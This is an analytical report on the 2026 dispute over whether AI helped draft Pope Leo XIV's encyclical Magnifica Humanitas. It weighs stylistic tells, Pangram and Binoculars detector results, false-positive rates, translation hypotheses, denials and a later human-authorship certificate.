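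An encyclical on AI might well discuss what is genuine and what is fake, so Zhang then asked whether the subject could explain the word. One of the nine uses is in a quotation from Benedict XVI. In another, about people who come to believe that nothing is "genuinely true", the meaning depends on the word. Zhang judged the other seven suspicious because they add only emphasis. In paragraph 35, for instance, Leo mentions policies that "genuinely promote" better living conditions.

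This is fair evidence that the subject is not the cause, but weaker evidence that a machine wrote the text, because people also write unnecessary adverbs. The quotation from Benedict contains the phrase "genuinely sustainable", so the Vatican's English translators were already using "genuinely" in 2009.

To test whether Leo simply likes the word, Zhang read a 14-page chapter of Leo's 1987 doctoral thesis and found neither "genuine" nor "genuinely", and no em-dashes in Leo's own prose. One chapter is a small sample, and this one is almost forty years old. Zhang also argued that popes draft little of their encyclicals, so the adverbs they favor would rarely reach the final text. If so, it would be better to compare *Magnifica Humanitas* with what its drafters wrote before chatbots existed, but the Vatican has not named them.

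The tricolon count was the least certain of the three. Zhang could not find tricolons with a simple search, so Claude Code, a software agent running Claude Opus 4.7, counted them in *Magnifica Humanitas* and seven earlier encyclicals. Three of the seven were by Francis, two by Benedict, one by the two of them jointly and one by Leo XIII. By this count, strict tricolons were noticeably more prominent in the new encyclical.

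Zhang called the result only a partial confirmation. Benedict used far more tricolons than Francis, so popes' use of them varies widely even without AI. What counts as a tricolon is also subjective, and Zhang considered the model's figures a rough estimate that someone should check by hand.

Two phrases from the encyclical's opening pages show the difficulty with counting groups of three. In paragraph 1, Leo XIV calls Christ "the Way, the Truth and the Life", which comes from John's Gospel. In paragraph 7, he describes the building of Babel as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", which Zhang found a bit too neat. A count treats both phrases the same, although only the second could be evidence of AI writing.

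### What Pangram flagged

The encyclical was too long to paste into Pangram whole, so Zhang began with the first 20 paragraphs. Pangram flagged 11% of that text as AI. It rated paragraphs 7 and 8, in which Leo retells the stories of Babel and Nehemiah, most likely to be AI. Zhang then spot-checked other parts. Some paragraphs scored between 40% and 100% AI, and most scored 0%.

The first 20 paragraphs have roughly 3,500 words, so 11% is a little under 400 words. Paragraphs 7 and 8 together have about 445. If the percentage is based on word count, Pangram could have flagged little or nothing else in these 20 paragraphs, and the lines in paragraphs 9 and 10 that Zhang had picked out by ear probably passed as human.

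The tells Zhang counted don't closely match the passages Pangram flagged either. Paragraphs 7 and 8 contain one em-dash between them and no use of "genuinely", while paragraph 10 alone has four em-dashes. The Pangram result is therefore useful as separate evidence, since it does more than repeat Zhang's counts. But in the opening section, at least, the software and the human reader flagged somewhat different sentences.

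To check whether Pangram mistakes papal prose in general for AI writing, Zhang ran the first 20 paragraphs of each of the four previous encyclicals through it. Pangram rated all of them 100% human with high confidence. It gave the same result for samples from Benedict XVI, John Paul II, Leo XII and Leo XIII. Zhang tested the two earlier Leos in both English and Latin.

These controls are useful but small. At Pangram's average segment length, four sets of 20 paragraphs make about 40 segments. Finding no errors in 40 segments is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, the ten or so segments at the start of *Magnifica Humanitas* would produce at least one false flag about half the time. The samples from other popes lower that upper limit somewhat, but the controls alone can't rule out a mistake about paragraphs 7 and 8.

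The flags elsewhere in the text make a single accident a less likely explanation, although a stylistic habit unique to the new encyclical could have caused repeated false flags. Critics also objected that Pangram may have trained on the older encyclicals, which would make their clean results weaker evidence.

Zhang also tested the transcript of the address in which Leo presented the encyclical. Pangram labelled it 100% human. The transcript has three em-dashes and does not use "genuine" or "genuinely". Zhang took this as evidence that Leo or his main speechwriter does not draft speeches with AI. In a later reply to readers, Zhang reported that someone had run an entire earlier book by Leo through Pangram, which did not flag it as AI-written either. Zhang called this limited evidence that the software does not misclassify Leo's own language.

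Pangram's "human" label on the 2026 address is weaker evidence than an "AI" label would have been, because Pangram misses AI text more often than it wrongly flags human text. When Zhang had a model write drafts from an outline, Pangram flagged only some of them.

### Could translators have caused the result?

Zhang could not rule out that the drafters wrote the encyclical without AI, perhaps in Italian, and that the translators then used a language model to produce the English. But Zhang thought this very unlikely, for three reasons.

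The tells also appear in the Italian text. Zhang, who doesn't speak Italian, gave the Italian version and the list of suspicious English passages to Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Both models judged that the tells had carried over, and Zhang asked Italian speakers to check. Source Library later counted the dashes in the Italian text and found that they occur at about three times the rate in its human-written comparison texts.

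Finding the tells in both versions does not show which version came first or who introduced them, because the tells would survive translation in either direction. A faithful translator keeps a list of three as a list of three, and often keeps the punctuation as well.

In a second, more informative test, Zhang ran the first 20 paragraphs of the Italian text through Pangram. It flagged more of the Italian than of the English, and the flagged Italian passages appeared to include all those it had flagged in English. Zhang had expected no flags in the Italian if only the English translators had used AI, and so inferred that AI use probably began at the drafting stage.

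Zhang at first warned that Pangram's accuracy in Italian was unknown, then on 28 May added a link to an Italian study that had found almost no false positives. A commenter under *No Magnifica Humanitas is not AI written*, a LessWrong rebuttal, said the study used newspaper articles published before 2020. A 2026 encyclical differs from those articles in genre and date.

Another difficulty is that the test works only if Italian was the original language, and a Vatican official had told reporters that there was no original version. If some passages began in English or Spanish and a translator used AI to put them into Italian, Pangram might flag the Italian. If translators used AI to make both versions from a draft in a third language, Pangram might flag both. The result therefore counts only against the form of the translation hypothesis in which people wrote the Italian and only the English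 came from a machine.

For the third test, Zhang took a random excerpt from the Italian text of *Fratelli Tutti* and had three leading models, Gemini 3.1, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude 4.7, translate it into English with web search turned off. The translations differed from one another and from the official one. Pangram labelled all three machine translations 100% human. Zhang concluded that machine translation of a human text does not normally trigger the detector.

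This is the most direct of the three tests because it does not depend on which language came first, but its sample is very small. Even if the three translations counted as independent samples, three unflagged results would be compatible with a true flag rate as high as 63%. Pangram also rated most paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* as human, so a single excerpt chosen at random could easily have gone unflagged even if translators had produced the new encyclical in exactly the same way. A better test would machine-translate several whole encyclicals and compare the share of flagged text.

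Daniel Filan suggested the *Fratelli Tutti* test and told Zhang about the Italian accuracy study. Zhang referred readers to Filan's companion analysis for more on the Italian text. The two used the same detector and shared methods, so their findings would not be fully independent even if they agreed.

### The weaker case for Claude

Zhang was more sure that the drafters had used an AI model than which model it was. The first reason for naming Claude was that Zhang uses it more than any other model for work and thought its rhythm and vocabulary were recognisable in the encyclical. Zhang admitted that this judgement was hard to explain and therefore more likely to be wrong.

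The other evidence was about single words. "Genuinely" pointed towards Claude. Four words that Zhang associates with ChatGPT ("delve", "meticulous", "tapestry" and "goblins") did not appear, which Zhang considered moderate evidence against heavy use of that model. But few human drafters would use a word like "goblins" in an encyclical either, so the absence of these words would be expected whoever wrote it. Zhang did not know the habits of Gemini, Grok, Mistral and several other models well enough to test for them.

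Zhang used the word "genuinely" first to argue that a machine had written parts of the text and then to identify the machine. If the word came from a human drafter or translator, both conclusions lose support. Zhang was only moderately confident that the machine was Claude, noting that the models resemble each other and that the drafters could have used more than one.

A reader replying to Zhang also proposed that Claude had written paragraphs 98 and 100 and a person had written paragraph 99. In paragraph 98, Leo writes that even the people who design AI systems understand them only partly. In paragraph 100, he warns about simulated affection in a sentence that contains both a pair of em-dashes and "genuinely helpful". Paragraph 99 has no em-dashes and denies outright that AI has emotions or a conscience. The reader thought Claude would never rule out having a mind so firmly.

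The reading is ingenious, but the contrast has simpler explanations. A drafter could get such a denial by asking a chatbot to set out Catholic teaching on the point. Changes of style between paragraphs are also normal in a document that several people have drafted. The reader had also gone looking for the pattern after reading Zhang's post.

### What Zhang concluded about the pope

Zhang's title names Claude as the author, and the post describes the encyclical as written "in large part" by AI. Zhang thought that only some Vatican officials had relied heavily on AI and that many others, probably including Leo, had not used it. Zhang also tentatively guessed that Leo did not approve of using AI for encyclicals and may not have known that anyone had.

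This conclusion is based on how widely Pangram's scores varied between sections and on the fact that popes do not usually draft most of their encyclicals themselves. The scores would vary this way if different officials drafted different sections and only some of them used a chatbot.

The scores could also be uneven because Pangram catches only some of the text that language models have reworded. If a single editor had used a chatbot to polish the whole encyclical, Pangram might have flagged some paragraphs and passed others. The scores don't show who wrote a paragraph, and Zhang had no information from inside the Vatican about how officials had divided the work. The clean result on Leo's address is some evidence that he does not use AI, but it is not evidence that he was unaware of others using it.

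It is also unclear how much Zhang thought the software had done. One reader suggested that an aide had used Claude only to reword and polish the text near the end. Zhang replied that this might explain the dashes and the word "genuinely" but not the tricolons, and claimed to be able to tell light polishing from deeper involvement. But Zhang had trusted the tricolon count least of all the evidence. Without it, the claim that AI did more than polish the text depends on Zhang's own sense of the style and on the paragraphs that Pangram scored near 100%.

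Zhang's main defence was that each sign could have an innocent explanation, but it would be odd for all of them to point the same way by mistake. This argument is weaker if the signs share a cause. A human drafter with an emphatic, balanced style might use more dashes, adverbs and groups of three, which would then count as one sign rather than three. The Pangram flags are harder to explain this way, because the two paragraphs in the opening that Pangram flagged most strongly have so few of the dashes and adverbs.

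Readers asked whether a person could have picked up the style from reading AI text while researching the subject. Zhang thought this might explain a little of it. But he said that even people who work with AI for ten hours a day do not write like the suspicious paragraphs, and that borrowing a few of Claude's habits would not trigger Pangram. He offered no measurements for either claim. The published tests, mostly on older human writing, don't settle the question.

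Zhang also considered the possibility that officials had drafted this encyclical mainly in English, unlike earlier ones, and that English theological prose produces more false positives. Zhang thought this unlikely, but said that openness about the drafting could be persuasive, especially if it showed that some of the Vatican's English writers naturally sound like Claude. This is a reasonable test, but only the Vatican can carry it out.

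### The 62% and 46% figures

The Verge soon reported higher numbers from two further runs, in a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Using AI to write about the dangers of AI*. Someone had run the encyclical through Pangram section by section, and it flagged 62% of the first chapter as AI-generated. The Verge pasted roughly 2,000 words into Pangram, which estimated that 46% of them were AI-written.

The 62% and Zhang's 11% don't necessarily conflict, because the two runs barely overlap. Zhang's sample was the introduction and only four paragraphs of the first chapter, which begins at paragraph 17. The Verge's sample was a little under 5% of the encyclical. None of these results represents the whole text, and the result for a passage can depend on how much surrounding text the user pastes in with it.

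If the 62% figure is right, random error can't explain it. Either someone used AI on much of that chapter, or something about its prose consistently triggers false positives in Pangram.

The first chapter's contents fit both explanations. In it, Leo summarises how Catholic social teaching has developed since 1891, pope by pope and document by document. An aide might well ask a chatbot to summarise existing documents. But such a summary is also full of stock phrases and close paraphrase, and nobody had properly tested Pangram on that kind of text. The clean results on older encyclicals make a false positive less likely, though Zhang had mostly sampled their opening paragraphs and not their surveys of earlier teaching.

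Some outlets dropped qualifications as the story spread. The Verge had mentioned that other portions of the encyclical were rated as human-written. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reported that several sections had scored between 40% and 100%, but not that most of the paragraphs Zhang checked had scored 0%. Source Library, which was arguing against the accusation, described the entire encyclical as flagged 46% AI-written, though that figure came from The Verge's 2,000-word sample.

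The target of the accusation also shifted from officials to the pope. Zhang had argued that Leo probably had not used AI, but by July Dellinger was describing people in the AI world who alleged that the pope had used it to write the encyclical and called him a hypocrite. Dellinger added that the Vatican had never really acknowledged the allegations.

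## Late May and June 2026: denials, objections and a count of the whole text

Christopher Hale, a Catholic writer, posted the best-known denial on X in response to The Verge's article. He called the claim completely false and said that "the first drafts were literally written on paper with a pen". The post received about 33,000 likes.

Hale writes the Substack newsletter Letters from Leo. Interviewers introduced him as its author in PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* and in *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare podcast recorded two days after the encyclical came out. One LessWrong commenter said Hale had some Vatican connections but did not specify them. As the denial spread, people on social media called him "an editor" of the encyclical, which neither introduction supports, and said he had "confirmed"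 that Zhang was wrong.

Jordan Liles, a senior reporter at the fact-checking site Snopes, traced the rumour to Zhang's Substack post and The Verge's coverage of it. Zhang, who is a party to the dispute, later wrote that Snopes and The Atlantic had both asked Hale for evidence to support his statement and that he had given none.

Even if Hale is right about the pens, people could have used AI later. John Paul II wrote much of his 1987 encyclical by hand, and several Vatican offices then reworked it. According to the Italian report from January 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas* was already in its second draft, and three offices had yet to review it. Zhang pointed out that some officials could have used a chatbot after a handwritten first draft. Such a draft would be evidence against a chatbot having composed the whole encyclical from scratch, but Zhang had not claimed that.

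A LessWrong user who wrote one of the two posts calling the encyclical largely AI-written responded by accusing Hale of using AI in past work without disclosing it, and later admitted that the exchange could have been less abrasive. The accusation concerns Hale's credibility and is not evidence of how Vatican officials work.

### The Vatican's silence

The Vatican seems to have said nothing directly about the accusation. The closest thing to a statement is Leo's remark at the launch on 25 May, reported in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, that he wrote the encyclical after hearing from many different people. He said this the day before Zhang's post, so it cannot be a reply. Popes also customarily speak of encyclicals as their own writing, whoever drafted them.

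Leo took questions on AI during a flight back from France on 28 September and told reporters that fears about AI going out of control were not "fake news". His remarks quoted in AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* are about safety and regulation, not how he wrote the encyclical.

The silence is poor evidence of whether anyone used AI. The Vatican rarely discusses who drafts encyclicals, and to deny that AI was used, it would have to find out what every drafter, reviser and translator had done. An official who knew that someone had used a chatbot would also have a reason to keep quiet.

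Without a statement, some people argued from what the Vatican was likely to do. One LessWrong critic thought it did not need AI, since reading and writing formal documents is a large part of what priests do, and several people would have reviewed the text. Another commenter answered that many people now write with AI, so it would hardly be shocking if some Vatican officials did too. The number of people involved supports both arguments, because it raises both the chance that a drafter used a chatbot and the chance that a reviewer would catch it.

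Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* notes that in February 2026 the Vatican joined with the company Translated to offer live AI translation to people attending Mass. That makes it easier to believe that an official would use such a tool for a document, but translating a service live is very different from drafting papal teaching.

### The claim about Chris Olah

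A reader commenting on Linch Zhang's post wrote, without giving a source, that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had "basically helped" Leo write the encyclical. Olah's documented role was speaking at the launch. Engadget reports that the pope presented his remarks alongside Olah, and AP describes the event as part of a Vatican effort to engage Silicon Valley.

The mistake may come from Spadaro's comment that the Vatican consulted AI engineers. He did not name them, and consulting engineers does not mean that they wrote the text. Olah's presence is not evidence that the drafters used Claude either. The Vatican could invite someone from Anthropic to speak whether or not its officials used Claude.

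### Had Pangram already seen the older encyclicals?

Zhang's main control was a set of samples from older encyclicals, which Pangram had rated entirely human. The LessWrong critic replied that Pangram must have trained on those encyclicals, and that nothing else could plausibly produce a score of 0% AI every time. The critic joked that if Pangram later trained on *Magnifica Humanitas*, its score would also fall to 0%.

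Training could explain the clean results, but they would not be very surprising without it, even if Pangram were fairly inaccurate. The opening sections of four encyclicals make only about 40 segments. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, Pangram would pass all 40 more than 99% of the time, and at 2% it would still do so 45% of the time.

One commenter replied that a small company was unlikely to have trained on the entire internet, or on texts that interest so few people. This is a guess, since Pangram started with 28 million documents and the encyclicals are free on the Vatican's website. Another argued that the software is too small to memorise that much text, and the test on 45 scanned books supports this.

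The third reply was that if Pangram had trained on encyclicals, it should have learned that their style is human, which would make it less likely to flag a new one. Pangram's synthetic mirrors complicate this, because a network trained on encyclicals would also have been trained on machine-written imitations of them and learned to tell the two apart. That would help it recognize a new encyclical in the old style as human, but it could wrongly flag one that new drafters wrote in a different style without using AI.

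One reader proposed a better control: obscure religious or institutional texts from before 2022, unlikely to be in the training data and matched to the encyclical for formality, language and whether they were translations. Zhang offered to run ten documents of the reader's choice. Old diocesan letters or unpublished seminary lectures would test whether the software misjudges the genre, as well as whether its results depend on having been trained on a text.

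### Formal religious prose

Another commenter on Linch Zhang's post had tested part of an essay from the religious magazine First Things. Pangram labelled one paragraph as AI with high confidence and the others as human. The commenter doubted the label because the paragraph fitted the surrounding argument, drew on philosophy the essayist knew well, and matched the style the essayist had used since long before chatbots. The commenter also said that a paragraph from an older encyclical, written before AI tools could have helped, had come back as "AI-assisted".

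The encyclical paragraph is the stronger of the two cases, because nobody can be sure how a recent essay was written. If the report is accurate, the paragraph is a definite false positive on the same kind of text as the one in dispute. It also counts against the idea that Pangram passes old encyclicals because it has memorized them. But Pangram gave the paragraph its intermediate label, which is less reliable than its plain AI label, and one example is not enough to estimate an error rate. The same commenter later read more of the research on Pangram and decided that AI use was much more likely than not.

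Other readers objected to the stylistic tells. One, who had been married to an Anglican minister for 14 years, pointed out that groups of three are standard in sermons and that priests learn to build sermons at seminary. The reader added that Leo generally says "brothers and sisters" three times in a homily. Zhang answered that Leo's launch address had sounded human and that Pangram had classified it as human. That is a fair reply about Leo's own speaking style, but it doesn't address the other priests who may have drafted the encyclical.

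One reader suggested that Leo and Claude would naturally sound alike because Leo is the first American pope and Claude writes like a formal contemporary American, but ended up thinking this explanation insufficient. It would also require Leo, or another American, to have written many of the sentences.

On LessWrong, someone cited an essay by a Kenyan writer who argues that chatbots sound like Kenyans, whose schools reward balanced sentences and groups of three. Zhang replied that Pangram had labelled the essay as AI. Another reader then ran a passage from it through Pangram, which rated it 100% human. Zhang attributed the conflict to false negatives, which are more common with Pangram than false positives. That is possible, but if every human label is dismissed as a false negative while AI labels are accepted, no result can count in the writer's favour. The exchange leaves open whether Pangram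 tends to label the writing of people trained in this style as AI.

Source Library compared *Magnifica Humanitas* with seven earlier encyclicals instead of only recent ones. Francis turned out to be a poor baseline for dashes. Benedict XVI's *Spe Salvi* (2007) has about 80 per 10,000 words, compared with 31 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, 27 in Benedict's *Caritas in Veritate* and 24 in John Paul II's *Fides et Ratio*. *Magnifica Humanitas* ranks second of the eight, but its rate is within the range that popes reached before chatbots existed. Leo's own speeches have a similar rate, so the dashes may be a habit of his or of the people around him.

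This leaves the dashes with little value as evidence. It does less to discredit "genuinely", which Source Library did not count separately, and it has no bearing on the Pangram flags.

Source Library also ran its own version of the Binoculars detector on every numbered paragraph. Binoculars compares how predictable a passage is to two related language models, and a lower score means the text is more machine-like. A random paragraph of *Magnifica Humanitas* scored as more machine-like than a random paragraph of Francis's *Dilexit Nos* 51% of the time, and 55% of the time in Italian. Neither figure was significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

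The researchers then had Claude write 16 paragraphs in the style of an encyclical, to see how known AI text would score:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude's imitation encyclical | 0.947 |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | 0.975 |
| *Dilexit Nos* | 0.979 |
| Leo's speeches | 0.987 |

Source Library concluded that the encyclical is only 12% of the way from human writing to Claude's, with *Dilexit Nos* as the human end of the scale. With Leo's speeches as the human end, the figure would be 30%. The detector is also weak, as Source Library acknowledges, because it used a much smaller pair of models than the ones that did well in published tests. A paragraph of the encyclical scored as less machine-like than one of Claude's only about two-thirds of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Claude didn't influence the text.

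Binoculars and Pangram also flagged different passages. Binoculars gave its most machine-like scores to paragraphs that string together quotations from popes and councils, and its most human scores to vivid passages such as the story of Babel. Pangram most strongly flagged the paragraphs on Babel and Nehemiah. The familiarity of the quotations probably explains the Binoculars scores, but it doesn't explain Pangram's flags on those two paragraphs, and neither does the general warning that detectors mistake doctrine for AI writing.

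John Lussier ran a second home-made test, which favoured the encyclical more strongly. He compared recent encyclicals with a collection of AI writing and reported on X that only *Centesimus Annus* (1991) resembled the AI writing less than *Magnifica Humanitas* did. In the comments under Linch Zhang's post, Zhang asked whether the method could tell AI text from human text that it had not seen before. The reply was that this was unnecessary, because the method only measured similarity. Zhang was right to ask, because texts can be similar in subject, vocabulary or sentence length. Unless a measure gives known AI encyclicals higher scores than human ones, its ranking is weak evidence of authorship.

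### Suspicious texts are the ones people test

People seldom choose texts at random to run through a detector. Zhang tested *Magnifica Humanitas* because some of its lines already sounded like AI. One LessWrong commenter argued that writers who share a chatbot's habits are more likely to be tested, and that Pangram's flag then adds little to the suspicion that prompted the test.

Suppose, for example, that people write 1,000 texts without AI, and 20 of them happen to sound like a chatbot. A detector wrongly flags five of those 20 and none of the rest. Its false positive rate is 0.5% across all 1,000 texts, but 25% across the 20 that a suspicious reader would bother to test.

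Zhang replied that the effect would be small unless AI writing was rare, and asked for numbers. If the example also included 200 machine-written texts, 100 of which sounded like a chatbot, and the detector caught 85 of those 100, the suspicious reader would get 90 flags, five of them wrong (about 6%). If it included only 20 machine-written texts, ten of which sounded like a chatbot, and the detector caught nine of those ten, five of the 14 flags would be wrong (36%).

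So the reply depends on how common AI writing is among texts of the same kind. In 2026 it is common on the internet at large, which is what Zhang had in mind, but the dispute is about how common it is in papal documents. Selection is also an issue within the encyclical, since Zhang and The Verge tested only parts of it.

### Taking phrases from a chatbot's comments

Some readers accepted that the encyclical contained traces of Claude but doubted that Claude had drafted any of it. One suggested on LessWrong that a drafter had written the text and asked Claude for comments. Claude's suggested rewordings would contain many dashes, and groups of three, or triads, would survive because Claude's feedback on them would be favorable. This reader adjusted the count of triads for length and found it high, though not the highest among the encyclicals. The number of explicit triads stood out, but the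 reader thought raw chatbot prose would have contained far more.

Zhang claimed less than the post's title suggested. The title played on Jorge Luis Borges's "Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote", a story about a man who sets out to write *Don Quixote* again, word for word. Zhang believed that people had written most of the substance, including the arguments and the theological framing, but that AI had done much more than correct typos, polish sentences or help with translation. Zhang again cited the triads as the reason, but a chatbot asked to improve a paragraph can easily turn two examples into three.

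Zhang also suggested that the visible signs probably meant there was more AI involvement that nobody could see. This could be true, but no test of the text could disprove it.

In the comments on the Substack version of Linch Zhang's post, Zhang proposed another sign of heavy AI involvement: the text makes less sense on a second reading than on the first, because the software has affected the argument as well as the wording. Zhang found the treatment of Nehemiah in paragraph 8 strained, but admitted to not being strong in theology. Pangram had flagged the same paragraph. However, people wrote strained readings of the Bible long before chatbots existed, and a theologian would be a better judge of this one.

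Some readers care a lot about the difference between using AI to draft a text and taking suggestions from it. One wrote that using a language model to even out the style of a text with many authors might preserve its meaning better than an editing committee would, but still cringed at the thought of a model composing parts of an encyclical. Pangram's "AI-assisted" labels are meant to capture this difference, but they can't show whether a person had the idea or wrote the first draft.

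### The result for the whole encyclical

All the Pangram percentages above came from parts of the encyclical. Snopes reported that the whole text scored 94% human, 4% AI and 2% AI-assisted, with eight segments flagged. These three categories match those Pangram uses, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*.

Six per cent of 42,300 words is about 2,540 words, of which about 1,690 would be AI and 850 AI-assisted. The eight segments would average a little over 300 words each.

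Two of the earlier figures are consistent with this total. Zhang's 11% of the first 20 paragraphs is a little under 400 words, and The Verge's 46% of about 2,000 words is about 920. Even if none of those words overlap, they add up to roughly 1,300, half the number flagged in the whole-text scan. A sample from one of the few places where the flags are concentrated can easily score 46% when the whole text scores 6%.

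The 62% figure for the first chapter is harder to fit. If 62% of the chapter is no more than 2,540 words, the whole chapter has at most about 4,100. It begins at paragraph 17, and its survey of earlier teaching reaches Benedict XVI by paragraph 40, presumably with Francis still to come. The first 20 paragraphs average about 175 words. If the others are similar, paragraphs 17 to 40 alone have about 4,200 words, which is slightly too many. If the chapter ran to paragraph 45, it would have about 5,100 words, 62% of which is about 3,150.

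This is an estimate, because paragraphs vary in length. But the limit of 4,100 words is generous, since it assumes every flagged word in the encyclical is in the first chapter. Pangram had also flagged nearly 400 words in Zhang's sample, most likely in paragraphs 7 and 8, which come before the chapter. Without them, the limit is about 3,500 words, or 20 average-length paragraphs, and the chapter is almost certainly longer than that.

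The two runs therefore probably gave different labels to some of the same sentences. The most likely reason is that one run covered the encyclical section by section, which changes the context that Pangram uses to label each segment. A change of software version between the runs could also explain the difference. A looser definition of "flagged" would not, because the 6% already includes the AI-assisted segments.

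It isn't clear which run is more accurate. Surrounding human text could help the software recognise a formal but human paragraph, or could lead it to miss a machine-written one. The whole-text result is the only one that covers every chapter, and it is much lower than the figures in the headlines. If it is right, Zhang's post was wrong to say that the encyclical was written "in large part" by AI, at least as far as the wording goes.

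The 94% may overstate how much of the text people wrote, because Pangram misses some AI text. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, pointed The Atlantic to a test in which the software missed about one AI text in 70. At that rate, the total for the encyclical would hardly change. But Pangram misses far more text that a person wrote and a model reworded. In the study of scientific abstracts, it missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of such text. If all eight flags were correct and the miss rate for the encyclical were in that range, AI would have written or reworded between about 3,450 and 4,630 words, or 8% to 11% of the text. When The Atlantic's reporter put chatbot articles through a humanizer called Walter Writes AI, Pangram flagged none of the articles.

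A share this small also explains why Source Library could find nothing. Suppose Claude wrote 6% of the paragraphs and people wrote the rest in a style that its detector could not distinguish from that of *Dilexit Nos*. A human-written paragraph would then score as more machine-like than one from *Dilexit Nos* half the time, and one of Claude's perhaps two-thirds of the time. The overall figure would be:

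0.94 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.67 ≈ 0.51

Source Library reported that figure. Its test is good evidence that Claude did not write most of the encyclical, but it could not have detected a share as small as 6%.

### How many false flags to expect

The eight flags could still all be mistakes. At about 300 words per segment, the encyclical has about 140 segments. (The scanned books had slightly longer segments, which would make it 118, but this changes little.) The expected number of false flags is the number of segments multiplied by the false positive rate:

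- At Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000: 140 × 0.0001 = 0.014
- At a rate of 2%: 140 × 0.02 = 2.8

The 2% rate comes from a test by Russell and colleagues, in which Pangram flagged three of 150 human articles. It may be too high, because the test used an early version of Pangram and some of the supposedly human articles, published as late as 2024, could have contained AI text.

If errors were independent, the chance of eight or more false flags would be below one in a billion billion at the advertised error rate and just under 1% at a rate of 2%. The plain AI label covers two-thirds of the flagged words, so perhaps five of the eight segments received it. At a 2% error rate, five or more false flags would happen about 15% of the time. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation if the AI-assisted labels are unreliable and the error rate for church documents is well above the advertised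 one.

An error rate of 5.7% would produce eight false flags on average. That is far higher than almost any rate in the published tests, but Zhang's controls don't exclude it, because at that rate the 40 or so segments from the four previous encyclicals would still all pass about one time in ten.

The larger problem is that errors within one document are probably not independent. Eight flags might have a single cause, such as one drafter's habits.

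Clustered errors can change the odds enormously. Suppose the detector makes no errors in 999 of every 1,000 human-written documents, but a habit of style in the remaining one causes it to flag 10% of the segments. The average error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a human-written document of 140 segments gets eight or more false flags is about 1 in 1,000. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured how strongly Pangram's errors cluster within a document. The example shows only that a low average rate does not make several errors in the same text as unlikely as multiplying the rates would suggest.

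The positions of the eight segments would not settle the matter either. If they were all in one chapter, the drafter could have used a chatbot or simply have a style that resembles one. Scanning the older encyclicals in full would be more useful. Francis's *Laudato Si'*, *Fratelli Tutti* and *Dilexit Nos* total about 115,000 words, or roughly 380 segments. If Pangram flagged none of those, its error rate for Vatican prose of that period would probably be below 0.8%. *Magnifica Humanitas* would then be expected to have about one false flag at most, unless its drafters wrote differently from Francis's.

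## July 2026: the certificate for Maps of Hope

Alan Finkel, the founder of Proudly Human, approached Zlatko Skrbis, the vice-chancellor of Australian Catholic University, and offered to authenticate *Maps of Hope* as human-written. CathNews, an Australian Catholic news service, reported the offer in its summary of a Daily Telegraph article. When Proudly Human announced the result on 21 July, both men spoke about AI and human judgement in general, and neither mentioned the accusation that a machine had written parts of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

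### The company and its founder

Finkel is a neuroscientist and inventor who has served as Australia's chief scientist and as chancellor of Monash University. Schwartz (2026), in *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel*, describes a visit to the company's Melbourne office five months before the announcement. Finkel said the idea came to him in the first half of 2023, when he was about to publish a book on Australia's move to renewable energy and worried that people would think ChatGPT had helped him write it. He asked his publisher to print a note in the front. In the note, which Campus Morning Mail's *Former chief scientist and pandemic hero, Alan Finkel* quotes, Finkel declared under the words "certification of human origin" that AI software had no role in the authorship apart from web searching.

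The note gave Finkel some peace of mind, but he thought an author's word would not be enough in the long run. He wanted a label that people would trust as they trust the organic label on tomatoes. He recruited Trevor Woods, a former university executive, as chief executive, and the two developed a certification process with a few part-time engineers. Their firm, 23 First Corporation, now offers the ProudlyHuman mark for books, music, films, illustrations and jewellery.

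The company often presents its certifications as firsts. On 16 April, Proudly Human (2026) named Quibble, a Zurich publishing platform, as its first certified publisher and the Guardian Australia columnist Peter Lewis as its first certified journalist. Six days later, Proudly Human (2026) announced its first certified podcast, from a management-training company, as the latest in "a series of firsts". *Maps of Hope* became the first religious text it certified. The company published an Italian version of the announcement on 22 July and ran a newsletter item headed "Even The Pope Didn't Get A Shortcut" on 23 July.

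In July, Proudly Human also described itself as the only independent, international organisation of its kind. This claim depends heavily on the word "international", since *Who wrote your book?* in The Straits Times reports similar labels for books in Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

The company had much more to gain from a pass than a fail. A pass attached the pope's name to a young firm's product, while a fail would have embarrassed a university and a cardinal, and the public would probably never have heard about it. This doesn't show that the company bent its rules, and Finkel said the book went through the same process as any other. But he also said he had "total confidence" beforehand that it would pass, and called the certificate an acknowledgement of what the company already expected. That much confidence in the result is not ideal when judging a borderline score.

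### Who applied, and when

The university seems to have applied for the certificate. It published the book and holds the copyright, and at the book's Australian launch in early August, Finkel thanked it for being willing to go through the process and display the result. His remarks appear in Australian Catholic University's *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity*.

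The Vatican's role is much less clear. Its Dicastery for Culture and Education collaborated on the book, and its publishing house gave the university permission to reprint the pope's texts, but neither fact means that Vatican officials asked for a certificate. Only GMX's *Pope Leo's speeches declared human-authored following his AI warnings* reports that they had a role in the certification. It says that Proudly Human worked with the university and "representatives from the Vatican", but doesn't name the representatives or say what they did. Proudly Human's announcement quotes Finkel and Skrbis but nobody from the Vatican.

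However, the company's rules would require some Vatican involvement. Authors or their representatives have to prove their identity and sign a declaration, and one of the authors is Cardinal Tolentino, who runs the dicastery and wrote the foreword. If the company applied its rules to every contributor, either Tolentino signed or someone signed for him. The same applies to Cardinal Parolin, who signed one of the ten papal texts, and to Leo himself. None of the accounts identifies who signed the declarations. A member of the dicastery's staff could have done the paperwork for all three. That would fit GMX's phrase without making the certificate a Vatican project.

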